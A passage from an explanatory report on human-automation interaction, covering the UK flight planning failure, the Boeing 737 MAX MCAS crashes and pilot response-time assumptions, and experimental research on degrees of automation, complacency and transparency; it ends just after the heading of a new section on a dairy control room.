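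The engineers followed their procedures for calling in more expert help, but these set few time limits. The on-call specialist was at home, tried to help remotely and then got stuck in traffic on the way in, arriving more than three hours after the failure. If the engineers had called the manufacturer at 09:06, when they first called the specialist, processing could have resumed at 10:54, just before the first restrictions. This estimate assumes that isolating the message and restoring the system would have taken as long as they did, which is optimistic because the engineers' earlier work helped the manufacturer to eliminate other causes.

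Controllers had more time than the engineers' alerts suggested, because their system stored flight data for the next four hours. But the stored data went out of date as flights changed, and staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, against the usual 700 to 800 in busy periods. NATS told the panel that it would have to restrict traffic after about two hours, however much data it stored. The limit was initially 360 flights an hour and had fallen to 30 by 13:00, although staff exempted some flights.

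NATS found no flight safety incidents resulting from the failure. In safety terms the system degraded gracefully, because controllers reduced traffic to what they could handle. But the failure badly disrupted passengers' travel. It affected more than 700,000 people, and the panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

The panel questioned why NATS scheduled its engineers around planned maintenance instead of traffic. NATS estimated that having a specialist on site at all times would cost between £11.5 million and £16.9 million a year. On these figures, the extra staff would pay for themselves only if they prevented a comparable failure every four to nine years. They might not have prevented this one, since the specialist's restarts did not work. The Civil Aviation Authority review recommended matching specialist cover to demand, with more in summer, which is easier to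 justify than constant cover.

Responsibility for the failure itself went back to the system's development. A NATS design document had described how to handle duplicate waypoints, but Frequentis Comsoft left that step out of the software, and neither company's testing caught the omission. The engineers on shift had to diagnose the failure without the knowledge they needed, and no one person was accountable for managing the whole incident. NATS recommended considering a single incident manager but warned that one person might lose track of a complex emergency.

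## The Boeing 737 MAX and assumed pilot reactions

When the British flight planning system failed in 2023, controllers had about two hours before they had to restrict traffic, but pilots whose flight controls fail may have only seconds. Boeing designed the 737 MAX airliner on the assumption that pilots would recognise a fault in one of its automatic functions and counter it almost at once. The crews of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 did not respond as Boeing expected, and all 346 people on the two aircraft died.

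The MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose further up when it was already high. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots call this adjustment trim and can make it themselves with switches on the control wheel. They can also raise the nose by pulling on the control column, which moves a different surface and takes continuous effort. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), on the Lion Air crash, by the Indonesian investigators KNKT, states that MCAS made the MAX handle so much like the previous 737 that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

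MCAS operated only when pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, and only if a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used one at a time. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again.

### Where the four seconds came from

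The US accident investigator's report on the two crashes, NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), lists four assumptions that Boeing based on guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA):

- Pilots will readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can override it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Doing so takes no exceptional skill or strength.
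- Pilots will immediately trim away any heavy force on the controls.
- Pilots will follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models. The third came from the FAA's flight-test guide, AC 25-7C, which assumes that the pilot "will take immediate action" to reduce such forces.

Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, according to the US House Transportation Committee (2020), which investigated the MAX. KNKT cites FAA guidance on autopilots and similar systems that allows at least one second for the pilot to recognise a failure and, during a climb, at least three more before recovery begins. These are minimum delays for a test. If a test pilot waits four seconds and then recovers, this shows that the aircraft can still be saved after that delay, but not that an airline pilot will act that soon. The nuclear standard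 ANS-58.8 also sets minimum times, but deliberately makes them longer than many crews need.

### What Boeing's simulator tests showed

In late 2012 Boeing tested an MCAS failure in a moving flight simulator. Engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would, up to 0.6 degrees, the design's limit at the time. The pilots could feel the column getting heavier and see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping. They could recover with the column alone. Boeing classified the failure as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

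The House Transportation Committee found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds, longer than assumed, to diagnose and respond to an MCAS activation in the simulator, and described the condition as "catastrophic". "The reaction time was long," a Boeing employee wrote in a November 2012 email that Fortune (2020) quotes. According to CBS News, six internal reports noted the result, but Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers. Business Jet Traveler reports that the committee accepted that no rule required Boeing to do so, but argued that there should be one. Although one slow response does not establish an average, it was a good reason to test more people, because test pilots generally know an aircraft better than airline pilots do.

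In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by about 0.27 degrees a second, so a pilot who trimmed after four seconds would have to undo about 1.1 degrees, and one who trimmed after nine seconds would have to undo nearly the full 2.5. Boeing said it had evaluated the new limit at low speed in the simulator and rated the result "minor", but KNKT concluded that the tests had never reached 2.5 degrees.

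The tests also did not simulate a faulty sensor or the other alarms it would set off, because Boeing wanted to see how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, reasoning that pilots would trim out each one.

### Treating the pilot as perfectly reliable

The "major" rating allowed Boeing to rely on one sensor. For a "hazardous" failure, it would have had to analyze the effects of every component fault, which would probably have exposed the weakness. A major failure may occur at most once in 100,000 flight hours, and a hazardous one at most once in ten million. Based on a single failure in the MAX's short record, KNKT estimated that a sensor failed about once in a million hours, which was acceptable for a major failure but ten times too often for a hazardous one. Boeing's figures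 for all 737s show 25 false stall warnings, mostly from these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours, which suggests a rate of about one in ten million.

KNKT points out that the calculation leaves out human error, although the crew is often the safeguard against the failure. The process industry's method shows what difference this makes. FAA guidance allows a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. If a sensor fails once in a million hours, and the aircraft crashes whenever the pilots do not cope, then

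*1/1,000,000 × pilots' failure probability ≤ 1/1,000,000,000*

so pilots could fail at most once in 1,000 cases. Brabazon and Conlin considered that exceptional for a complex task. With the lower sensor failure rate, pilots could fail once in 100 cases, which is the best that HSE accepts for alarm response. Boeing would have needed 299 successful trials in a row to support even the easier figure with 95 percent confidence.

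### One faulty sensor and five signals

Several systems on the MAX used the angle-of-attack reading, so one bad sensor produced a collection of symptoms. van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, trace how the fault spread:

| What the crew noticed | What it suggested | Why it happened |
|---|---|---|
| The captain's control column shook | The aircraft was about to stall | The sensor showed too high an angle |
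| "IAS DISAGREE" | An airspeed reading was wrong | Computers use the angle to correct air pressure readings |
| "ALT DISAGREE" | An altitude reading was wrong | The same correction affects altitude |
| "FEEL DIFF PRESS" | The system that sets the stiffness of the controls had a fault | That system uses airspeed |
| The nose kept trimming down | A normal trim function was working, or the stabiliser was running away | MCAS used the same sensor |

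Only the last symptom called for the "runaway stabilizer" procedure Boeing was relying on. In this procedure, pilots hold the column firmly, switch off the autopilot and automatic throttle, disconnect the electric trim motor with two cutout switches, and turn the trim wheel by hand. But a typical runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS moved the stabiliser for up to ten seconds and then stopped, and the pilots could reverse the movement before it started again. The column was also shaking so loudly that the crew may not have heard the trim wheel turning.

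An "AOA DISAGREE" message would have pointed to the sensor. It was missing on the Lion Air aircraft and did not work on about 80 percent of the MAX fleet, according to Business Jet Traveler. Boeing had also proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing's reasons were that MCAS worked automatically in the background and that pilots would respond to a failure with an existing procedure.

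### The flight before the Lion Air accident

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar replaced the Lion Air aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair shop in the United States had miscalibrated it. The captain's control column then shook for the whole flight to Jakarta.

This crew solved the problem. The captain knew about the new sensor and had help from crew members who were travelling as passengers. After 12 MCAS activations, the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain used the cutout switches to cut power to the trim motor. When the captain switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so the captain switched it off again and the crew trimmed by hand until landing. According to KNKT, the crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise and understand the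 problem, 55 times the assumed four seconds.

After landing, the captain reported that the speed and altitude readings had disagreed, but not the shaking column or the use of the cutout switches. The next crew therefore had to start the diagnosis again. The cockpit recorder did not capture them discussing the aircraft's earlier faults.

### Lion Air flight 610

The next morning, the column began to shake as the nose lifted off the runway. The times below, calculated from KNKT's flight history, start at that moment.

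| Time | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The captain's column starts to shake | Detection |
| 0:09 | The first officer reports that the airspeeds disagree | Detection |
| 0:37 | The first officer reports that the altitudes disagree | Detection |
| 1:02 | The captain asks for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer does not respond | Diagnosis |
| 1:58 | The flaps finish retracting and the nose trims down for ten seconds | New fault |
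| 2:09 | The captain trims the nose up | Action |
| 3:56 | The first officer cannot find the airspeed checklist | Diagnosis |
| 4:42 | The first officer starts reading the checklist | Diagnosis |
| 4:52 | The flaps, extended again earlier, are back up and MCAS resumes | Fault returns |
| 10:19 | The first officer takes control | Action |
| 10:58 | The first officer says the aircraft is flying down | Detection |
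| 11:19 | The flight recorder stops | |

The crew detected each problem quickly but focused on the wrong one. Unreliable airspeed was a reasonable and correct diagnosis of the first alerts, but it did not explain why the nose kept trimming down, and the airspeed checklist had no step that would stop it.

For more than five minutes, the captain countered MCAS by trimming the nose back up after each activation. This worked, but the captain did not tell the first officer how much trimming it took. The first officer was busy with the checklist and the radio, as controllers issued eight heading changes after hearing of a "flight control problem". The crew did not declare an emergency, which would have given the flight priority.

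After the first officer took over, MCAS trimmed the nose down for about 24 seconds in total, and the first officer trimmed it up for about ten. Pulling on the control column could not compensate for the difference. The force on the column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75.

A partial solution was therefore lost at the handover. The captain had found an action that kept the aircraft flying without knowing why it was necessary, which made it harder to pass on.

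### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

By March 2019 pilots had better information, because on 7 November 2018 the FAA had ordered an addition to the MAX's flight manual. The addition described the effects of a faulty angle-of-attack sensor and instructed pilots to set the cutout switches to the cutout position and leave them there.

Shortly after the Ethiopian aircraft took off, its left sensor showed an angle 59 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's column shook, the left airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the right, and a general caution alert came on. After the flaps retracted, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. About three seconds later, the captain began to trim the nose back up but only partly reversed the movement. Five seconds after the captain stopped, MCAS activated again. The captain fully countered this second movement, but the aircraft was still out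 of trim from the first one.

The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, according to the NTSB's summary of the preliminary investigation. They had diagnosed the problem well enough to select the right procedure, but the action failed. The switches stopped MCAS but also disconnected the electric trim the crew needed to raise the nose. At that speed, the force of the air made the trim wheel hard to turn, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

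The recorder showed two brief trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which indicates that the crew had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. The crew would have been much better off if they had fully trimmed the aircraft before using the switches, but the delay and the partial correction had already left them with less time and heavier controls.

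### Which response the four seconds measured

The Lion Air captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds after the first uncommanded movement began, but did not use the electric trim until about 11 seconds after it began. The Ethiopian captain trimmed after about 12 seconds. Both trim times were close to the test pilot's ten-plus seconds in 2012, and both crews look slow if their reactions are measured only by when they trimmed. KNKT explains that pilots were reacting to the growing force on the column, not to MCAS, so it was understandable that they pulled first and trimmed later.

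Boeing was therefore roughly right that pilots would detect a problem, but wrong about what they would do next. A pilot can pull back on the column without having diagnosed anything, and on the MAX this instinctive response did less than on earlier 737s. On the earlier aircraft, pulling back interrupts electric nose-down trim. Boeing disabled that feature while MCAS was operating because MCAS could not have worked otherwise.

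### What regulators changed

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX and other manufacturers to reassess their own aircraft, considering every alert that could accompany a failure. It also wanted the FAA to pass this advice to foreign regulators, develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations, on diagnosis, called for design standards for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and then for a requirement to install such systems. KNKT similarly asked the FAA to review its assumptions with other regulators.

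The NTSB had an older example of the diagnostic problem in the 2009 crash of an Air France Airbus, which went down in the Atlantic after its airspeed probes became blocked. French investigators found that the series of failure messages had not helped the crew identify the cause. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had concluded that manufacturers had no way to evaluate how likely people were to make errors when operating a particular design.

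Under the redesign Boeing announced for the MAX, MCAS activates only if both sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading. Pilots can always override it with the column. The FAA also required a working "AOA DISAGREE" message, revised procedures and simulator training before it allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. These changes make it much less important how quickly pilots react, which is a better remedy than trying to make them react faster.

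The general rules have changed less directly. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required the FAA to make manufacturers consider "realistic pilot response times" when they significantly change an existing design. It also required new airliners to have alerting systems that help crews prioritise. Two years later Congress exempted aircraft already in the approval process from the alerting requirement, including the last two MAX models. But it required Boeing to give the MAX an additional check on the angle of attack and a way to silence false stall warnings. In August 2024 the FAA revised its main rule on system safety assessments, mostly to deal with hidden failures that become dangerous in combination with others. None of these measures replaced the four seconds with a figure based on how long airline pilots take to respond when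 several alarms sound at once.

### Did the automation fail?

Aviation Week notes that the MCAS software worked as designed in both accidents. A sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS lowered it. On a narrow definition, this was a failure of the sensor rather than the automation.

The Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making devoted a 2024 special issue to definitions of this kind. It centred on an article by the researchers Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson, who wanted experiments to include more realistic failures. They proposed three categories of problems that automation causes for people:

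- Elementary failures, in which a component or function stops working.
- Systemic failures, in which equipment, logic and functions interact badly.
- Breakdowns between people and automation, for example when the system has a hidden mode of operation.

Skraaning and Jamieson put human and organisational mistakes, such as poor training, in a separate group. In a reply to fifteen commentaries, they criticise designers who draw the boundaries of a system so narrowly that they can say the automation "hasn't failed".

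van Paassen and colleagues propose categories based on how the failure comes about, and give more weight to failures of foresight. Designers picture the situations in which automation will operate and write rules for them. MCAS had rules for an aircraft close to a stall, but none for one that was climbing normally while a sensor reported a stall. A person who could see the sensor reading and understood what MCAS was for would have concluded that the sensor was wrong. The pilots had no display of that reading, and MCAS had no means of making such a judgement. Skraaning and Jamieson accepted that their original list should have included failures of foresight.

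The choice of definition affects what researchers test. Skraaning and Jamieson cite a review by Kanaan and Donmez that classified 93 automation failures in studies of road vehicles. Only two of the studies used systemic failures. If the automation in an experiment only switches off, researchers learn little about how people cope when one fault sets off five misleading signals.

The main objection to a broad definition is that it could cover every bad outcome. Skraaning and Jamieson kept human and organisational mistakes separate for this reason, but several commentators complained that this invited people to blame operators. In response, Skraaning and Jamieson reworded parts of the list and rejected blame, but kept the separation. The separation is reasonable for designing experiments, where researchers need to know what they are varying. Accident investigations need the broader definition.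 In the case of the MAX, the information missing from the manuals was as important as the faulty sensor.

### Stabilise first, diagnose later

One commentary in the special issue questioned whether operators need these distinctions. In this view, a crew's immediate task is to regain a stable state, often by switching off the automation and doing its work by hand. They can look for the cause later if they have time, or leave the automation off until maintenance staff can examine it. Symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants similarly put stabilizing the plant before finding the cause.

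The crew on the flight before the Lion Air accident did something like this. They disconnected the trim motor, flew by hand and left the fault to the engineers, without learning that MCAS existed. But they first had to notice that the stabiliser was the problem, because an operator has to know which system to switch off.

The accident crew may have had an even simpler option, which was to leave the flaps extended. The large nose-down movements began when the crew retracted the flaps, and they extended them again within seconds. For about two minutes the aircraft was easier to control. The crew then retracted the flaps again, without any discussion on the recording, and MCAS resumed. Following a rule such as "if a change makes things worse, reverse it and stay there" would have kept MCAS off even if nobody had identified it. This is much easier to see in hindsight than it would have been in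 the cockpit, with a stall warning active and two different airspeed readings.

Flight 302 shows that switching off the automation is not always enough to stabilise the aircraft. The crew disconnected the motor while the nose was still trimmed down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. A procedure that puts stability first has to specify the state the crew should reach, as well as the switches they should move.

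### The double bind

Indonesian regulations make the captain responsible for deciding whether an aircraft is fit to fly and for discontinuing the flight if it is not. The Lion Air captain kept that responsibility throughout the flight and also had formal authority over MCAS, because the cutout switches were within reach. But the captain had not heard of MCAS, could not see the reading it was using, and could not stop it by pulling on the column.

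Human factors researchers call this the responsibility-authority double bind. The operator has to answer for the outcome but has lost much of the power to change it. Operators are blamed for not intervening when the automation fails, and for human error when they intervene and make matters worse. The Lion Air crew were paying attention, but the checklist they were following could not help them. Their case does not fit the common description of the problem as complacency, which implies that everything would work if the operator paid attention.

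Whether an operator can fairly be held responsible depends on whether a person could identify the failure from the information and training available, and then still take control and recover in time. The previous crew of the Lion Air aircraft identified the failure, but they had extra people and nearly four minutes. The Ethiopian crew were hindered less by identifying the failure than by recovering from it, which became physically difficult after the first few seconds. Asking only whether the pilots followed the procedure would miss that difference.

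van Paassen and colleagues use the term "meaningful human control" for the condition that operators have a real possibility of controlling the outcome. They do not conclude that people must be able to override everything. Pilots cannot take over from the computers that regulate a modern jet engine, and because those computers are very reliable, manual control would not make the aircraft safer. Nobody expects the pilot to catch a mistake by the engine computer within four seconds, so its manufacturer has to make it reliable enough without that help. Boeing counted on the pilots to catch mistakes by MCAS, and then left it out of their manual.

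## Experiments on automating one stage or all of them

MCAS went through the whole sequence, from reading a sensor to moving the stabiliser, without needing the pilots' approval. A less automated system might have stopped at a warning and left the rest to the crew. Since about 1990, psychologists have run experiments on how far along the sequence automation should go and how well people recover when it fails.

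### Four stages, each with levels

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that automation can take over into four stages. The tank from the first example shows what each would involve:

| Stage | Closest human stage | What a computer could do at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Detection | Collect the readings and highlight the gauge's flat trend line |
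| Analysing information | Diagnosis | Compare the gauge with the inflow meter and report that the gauge is stuck |
| Choosing an action | End of diagnosis or start of action | Recommend closing the inlet by hand |
| Carrying out the action | Action | Close a valve itself |

The match is rough because noticing that something is abnormal takes some analysis, so detection extends into the second stage. Slides on NASA's website reduce the model to two questions, "what's going on" and "what do we do?", which puts the main boundary between the second and third stages.

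Designers can automate a stage to different degrees. Sheridan and Verplank described such levels in a 1978 report on undersea robots. At a low level of the third stage, the computer offers a set of options. At a higher level, it picks one and goes ahead unless the person vetoes it, and at the highest, it acts alone. Designers can also automate each stage to a different level. A hospital could automate diagnosis completely and leave treatment to a doctor, or let the doctor enter a diagnosis and have the computer propose treatment.

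Researchers combine stages and levels into one ranking, called the degree of automation. One system has a higher degree than another if it automates later stages, or the same stages more fully. Two systems cannot be ranked this way if one automates an early stage fully and the other automates a late stage slightly.

To allocate functions with the model, designers ask which stages of each function to automate, and how fully. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted them to start with the effects on the operator, because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. The effects they considered were workload, situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing and what it will do next), complacency and loss of skill. Designers then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. They can use the model to divide a single task,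 such as dealing with a stuck gauge, between people and machines, whereas the options in the British staffing guide assign whole tasks to one or the other.

### The lumberjack effect

Christopher Wickens, one of the model's three authors, and several colleagues expect more automation to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but also to make people less aware of the system and worse at coping when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall".

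The main evidence is a meta-analysis that Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two others published in 2014. According to *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020), it covered 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. For each experiment, the team ranked the systems from least to most automated and again by measured result, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means the measured result rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell every time, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship.

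| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction, but the workload average fell just short of statistical significance. More automation reduced workload in six experiments, made no difference in four and increased it in two.

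Rankings show only the direction of an effect, so an experiment in which people took one second longer to recover counts as much as one in which they took a minute longer, if both differences were significant. A designer checking the time condition needs the number of seconds, which the meta-analysis does not provide.

### Returning to manual control

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) measured the delay in seconds. They trained 204 students on a simulated air traffic control task and randomly assigned them to two equal groups. Everyone had to keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. In three half-hour sessions, they faced 30 pairs of aircraft that would have come too close without intervention.

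For the lower-degree group, the automation highlighted every pair of aircraft flying at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so the participants had to work out which ones needed action. For the higher-degree group, the automation found the conflicts and resolved them by sending one aircraft in each pair 1,000 feet higher. In both groups, it handled 24 conflicts correctly and missed the same six, which participants had to find and resolve themselves.

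The higher-degree group took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, but the groups did not differ significantly in the share they resolved. Keeping people involved in the analysis also had a drawback, because the lower-degree group raised more false alarms about aircraft that would have passed safely.

The delay probably arose before the action, since resolving a conflict took only a few clicks. Participants in the lower-degree group were already comparing flight paths when the automation missed a conflict, whereas those in the higher-degree group first had to notice that two aircraft were still on course for one. The experiment did not time detection and diagnosis separately, so it cannot show which took longer.

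A twelve-second delay matters more when there is less time to respond. The tank operator had eight minutes to spare and would hardly notice it, but a pilot with 15 seconds to save a landing would lose most of them. Averages can hide the delay. If the automation misses one conflict in five, a 12.1-second delay adds an average of about 2.4 seconds per conflict, but if it misses one in 1,000, the delay adds only about a hundredth of a second. That looks negligible even if the one late response ends in a collision.

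The 12.1-second figure covers only the missed conflicts that participants later resolved. Participants also saw a failure every 15 minutes on average, so they had good reason to stay alert. Someone whose automation has worked for years might take much longer.

Every three minutes, participants rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement on a ten-point scale. When a participant's workload was one point above their own average, the odds that they would resolve a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue, the factor was 1.40. These relationships did not depend on the degree of automation. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that a system could use these warning signs to reschedule tasks or change how much it automates. That looks premature because some of the signs are inconsistent. Higher trust was associated with better odds of resolving a missed conflict,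 but in the team's previous experiment rising trust had slowed people down.

### Why automating the choice of action is riskier

Six experiments in the meta-analysis compared a system that only analysed information with one that also chose or carried out an action. The average correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90 in these experiments, far stronger than the −0.34 for all the experiments. The meta-analysis concluded that risk rises most when automation moves from analysis to choice. This may be true, but the −0.90 is weak evidence for it, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had worked on both.

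A plausible explanation is that people remember things better when they have produced them themselves, so choosing an action helps an operator keep track of the system. An operator who learns from the computer that the gauge is stuck still has to think about where the liquid is coming from and which valve would stop it. If the computer also identifies the valve, the operator can follow the instruction without thinking about this, and is less prepared when the next instruction is wrong or does not come.

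Recommendations also depend on values in a way that diagnoses do not. Suppose a computer estimates a 10 percent chance of a gas leak, and shutting down would cost £3 million. If its designers put the cost of a leak at £50 million, it should recommend a shutdown whenever the chance exceeds 3 ÷ 50, or 6 percent. An operator who puts the cost at £20 million would wait until the chance exceeded 15 percent. The computer would therefore recommend a shutdown that the operator would not choose, even though the operator agrees with its diagnosis. The operator may come to regard the computer as unreliable although it has made no factual mistake.

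The meta-analysis advised designers to keep people who may have to take over at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions. It also cast doubt on the common recommendation of a medium level of automation, because it found no level below which automation brought benefits without drawbacks. Designers can keep people involved in this way only when a person has time to choose an action. Otherwise, they have to automate the response and accept that the operator will be poorly placed to take over from it.

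### Complacency and automation bias

Detection is slow partly because people stop checking automation that usually works. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reports broad agreement that a person is complacent when they are monitoring an automated system, check it less often than they should, and perform worse as a result.

This definition needs a standard for how often an operator should check the display. Suppose the tank had no alarm, a fault became visible 20 minutes before an overflow, and diagnosis and action took 11 minutes. The operator would have to look at the display at least every nine minutes. An operator who looked every five minutes would not be complacent, even if a faster fault caused an overflow before they could act.

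Researchers have most often measured complacency by counting the failures people miss or timing how long they take to notice them. This method is simple but somewhat circular, because it infers complacency from the result that complacency is supposed to explain. A person may also miss a failure because the display is poor.

Eye tracking gives more direct evidence. In one study, people who missed failures had looked at the automated part of the display less than people who caught them. But in two studies, moving that part to the centre of the screen did not eliminate complacency, which suggests that people can look at a display without paying attention to it.

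Researchers use questionnaires to try to identify people who are prone to complacency. An older one included items such as whether respondents felt safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller, which measures trust more than monitoring. Merritt and colleagues tested ten new items on 475 people online. The items about monitoring predicted how often respondents said they would check automation in imaginary situations, with a correlation of magnitude 0.42. Both measures were self-reports, and the researchers did not observe anyone monitoring a machine.

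Workload matters at least as much as personality. In one experiment, people with several tasks became more complacent when the automation was consistently reliable, but people with nothing else to do did not. Moving attention to the task that needs it can be sensible, but a manager who gives an operator more paperwork may be causing the complacency that accident investigators later attribute to the operator.

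Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated signals or advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the automation gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice. Researchers withhold warnings and give wrong recommendations, then count both kinds of error.

Experiments also need to measure how often people reject good advice. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a study of decision aids, uses "misuse" for accepting incorrect advice and "disuse" for rejecting correct advice. Someone who accepts everything from an aid that is right 90 percent of the time will also be right 90 percent of the time, without checking anything. Their overall score looks good even though they caught none of the aid's errors.

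### Nuclear crews and the case against the model

Most of the evidence for the lumberjack effect comes from students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), note that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. More automation improved routine performance in one of the four, worsened it in another and had no consistent effect in the other two. Only one of the four measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no relationship between that performance and the degree of automation.

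The two researchers had worked for years with nuclear operators in realistic simulators, and their 2018 presentation *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* lists studies going back to 1997. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they tested the lumberjack effect directly, using a simulator that reproduced a plant's full control room.

Eight crews worked with a computerised procedure system at four degrees of automation, the lowest being fully manual. While they were testing the plant's pressure relief valves, one stuck open, as at Three Mile Island, and the automated procedure could not continue. The best response was to close a second valve in the same line, and the crews had to do so again when later disturbances reopened the leak. The degree of automation did not significantly affect how quickly or how well they responded. Situation awareness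 improved as automation increased, the opposite of the prediction.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, for five reasons:

- The valve failed, not the automation. A procedure system that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a broken valve.
- The awareness measure asked operators how important various readings were. Knowing that a valve matters is different from knowing whether it is open.
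- The operators themselves reported worse cooperation with the automation and more trouble staying involved at higher degrees, and the study gave this little weight.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine and failure conditions.

The last objection rules out any claim that the experiment tested the whole effect. The sample size matters less now, because Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios and still found no difference in performance. The objection about the valve depends on the definition of automation failure. On a broad definition, a procedure that cannot continue because of a stuck valve has failed, and operators of real plants will meet such cases. But it is easier to notice that automation has stopped than that it is giving wrong instructions,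 and the experiment did not test wrong instructions.

Wickens and colleagues concede that it is still unknown whether the effect applies to experts in complex settings. The nuclear results are a good reason not to assume that the effect holds everywhere, but they do not show that it is absent from control rooms.

Jamieson and Skraaning also argue that the model is of little help to designers. Several airlines wrote policies that defined levels of cockpit automation as a fixed hierarchy, then abandoned them because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that do not form a single scale. A group of engineers working on automated oil drilling reviewed the idea over five or six meetings. When one of them asked at a 2014 workshop whether anybody found it useful, nobody said yes. The model also does not address questions that a control room designer has to answer,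 such as whether the crew should deal with many separate automated systems or with one that coordinates the rest.

In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) responds that simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others can address some of the doubts about its use in design. The simplified version, with its two questions about what is happening and what to do, seems useful for describing a design and spotting where an operator might lose track. It cannot replace testing with the people who will do the job, because it does not predict how long they will take to recover.

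### Showing what the automation is doing

If people recover slowly because they do not know what the automation is doing, designers could try showing them, which researchers call transparency. A basic display shows the automation's current goal or proposal, a fuller one adds the reasons for it, and the fullest adds the predicted results and their uncertainty.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviews 17 experiments, most of them on military tasks. Transparency generally improved performance, and only two experiments found that it increased workload. The results for situation awareness were mixed. Only four experiments used participants with relevant expertise, a weakness shared by the evidence for the lumberjack effect.

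One of the four, by Skraaning and Jamieson, consisted of three experiments with licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, displays showed the automation's activity beside the equipment it was controlling. Operators detected more process deviations and responded faster. Their situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, in which the system reported what equipment had failed and why. This suggests that showing the automation's activity helps operators detect problems and that explaining failures helps operators diagnose them.

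In the third experiment, a single automated system started up the whole plant, and operators got separate displays of its past and current activities. They detected fewer deviations than operators without the displays and checked the plant's own readings less, probably because the extra screens drew their attention away from the plant. The placement of information may therefore matter as much as the amount.

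Explanations also seem to work better than statements of confidence. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people made faster and more accurate decisions when an aid showed its reasoning. Their accuracy did not improve when the aid displayed a confidence rating, which gives an operator nothing to check.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether transparency prevents both misuse and disuse. For each of 120 missions, 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles with advice from a computer that was reliable either 65 or 90 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the computer's final scores for each vehicle. Others also saw how it had calculated them, including whether it had allowed for hazards such as thunderstorms. For an answer to count as correct,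 participants usually had to choose the right vehicle and say whether the computer's information was accurate, so accepting the advice without checking it earned little credit.

The fuller display made decisions faster and more accurate. With it, people using the less reliable computer no longer rejected more of its good advice than people using the reliable one. But the display did not stop people with the reliable computer from accepting its occasional bad advice. Gegoff and colleagues think these people checked the advice less because it was usually right. The screen showed an explanation that would have revealed the error, but only to people who read it. An operator who supervises very reliable automation may therefore need an alarm triggered by a separate sensor to prompt them to read the explanation.

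## A dairy control room: measuring the operator's causal share

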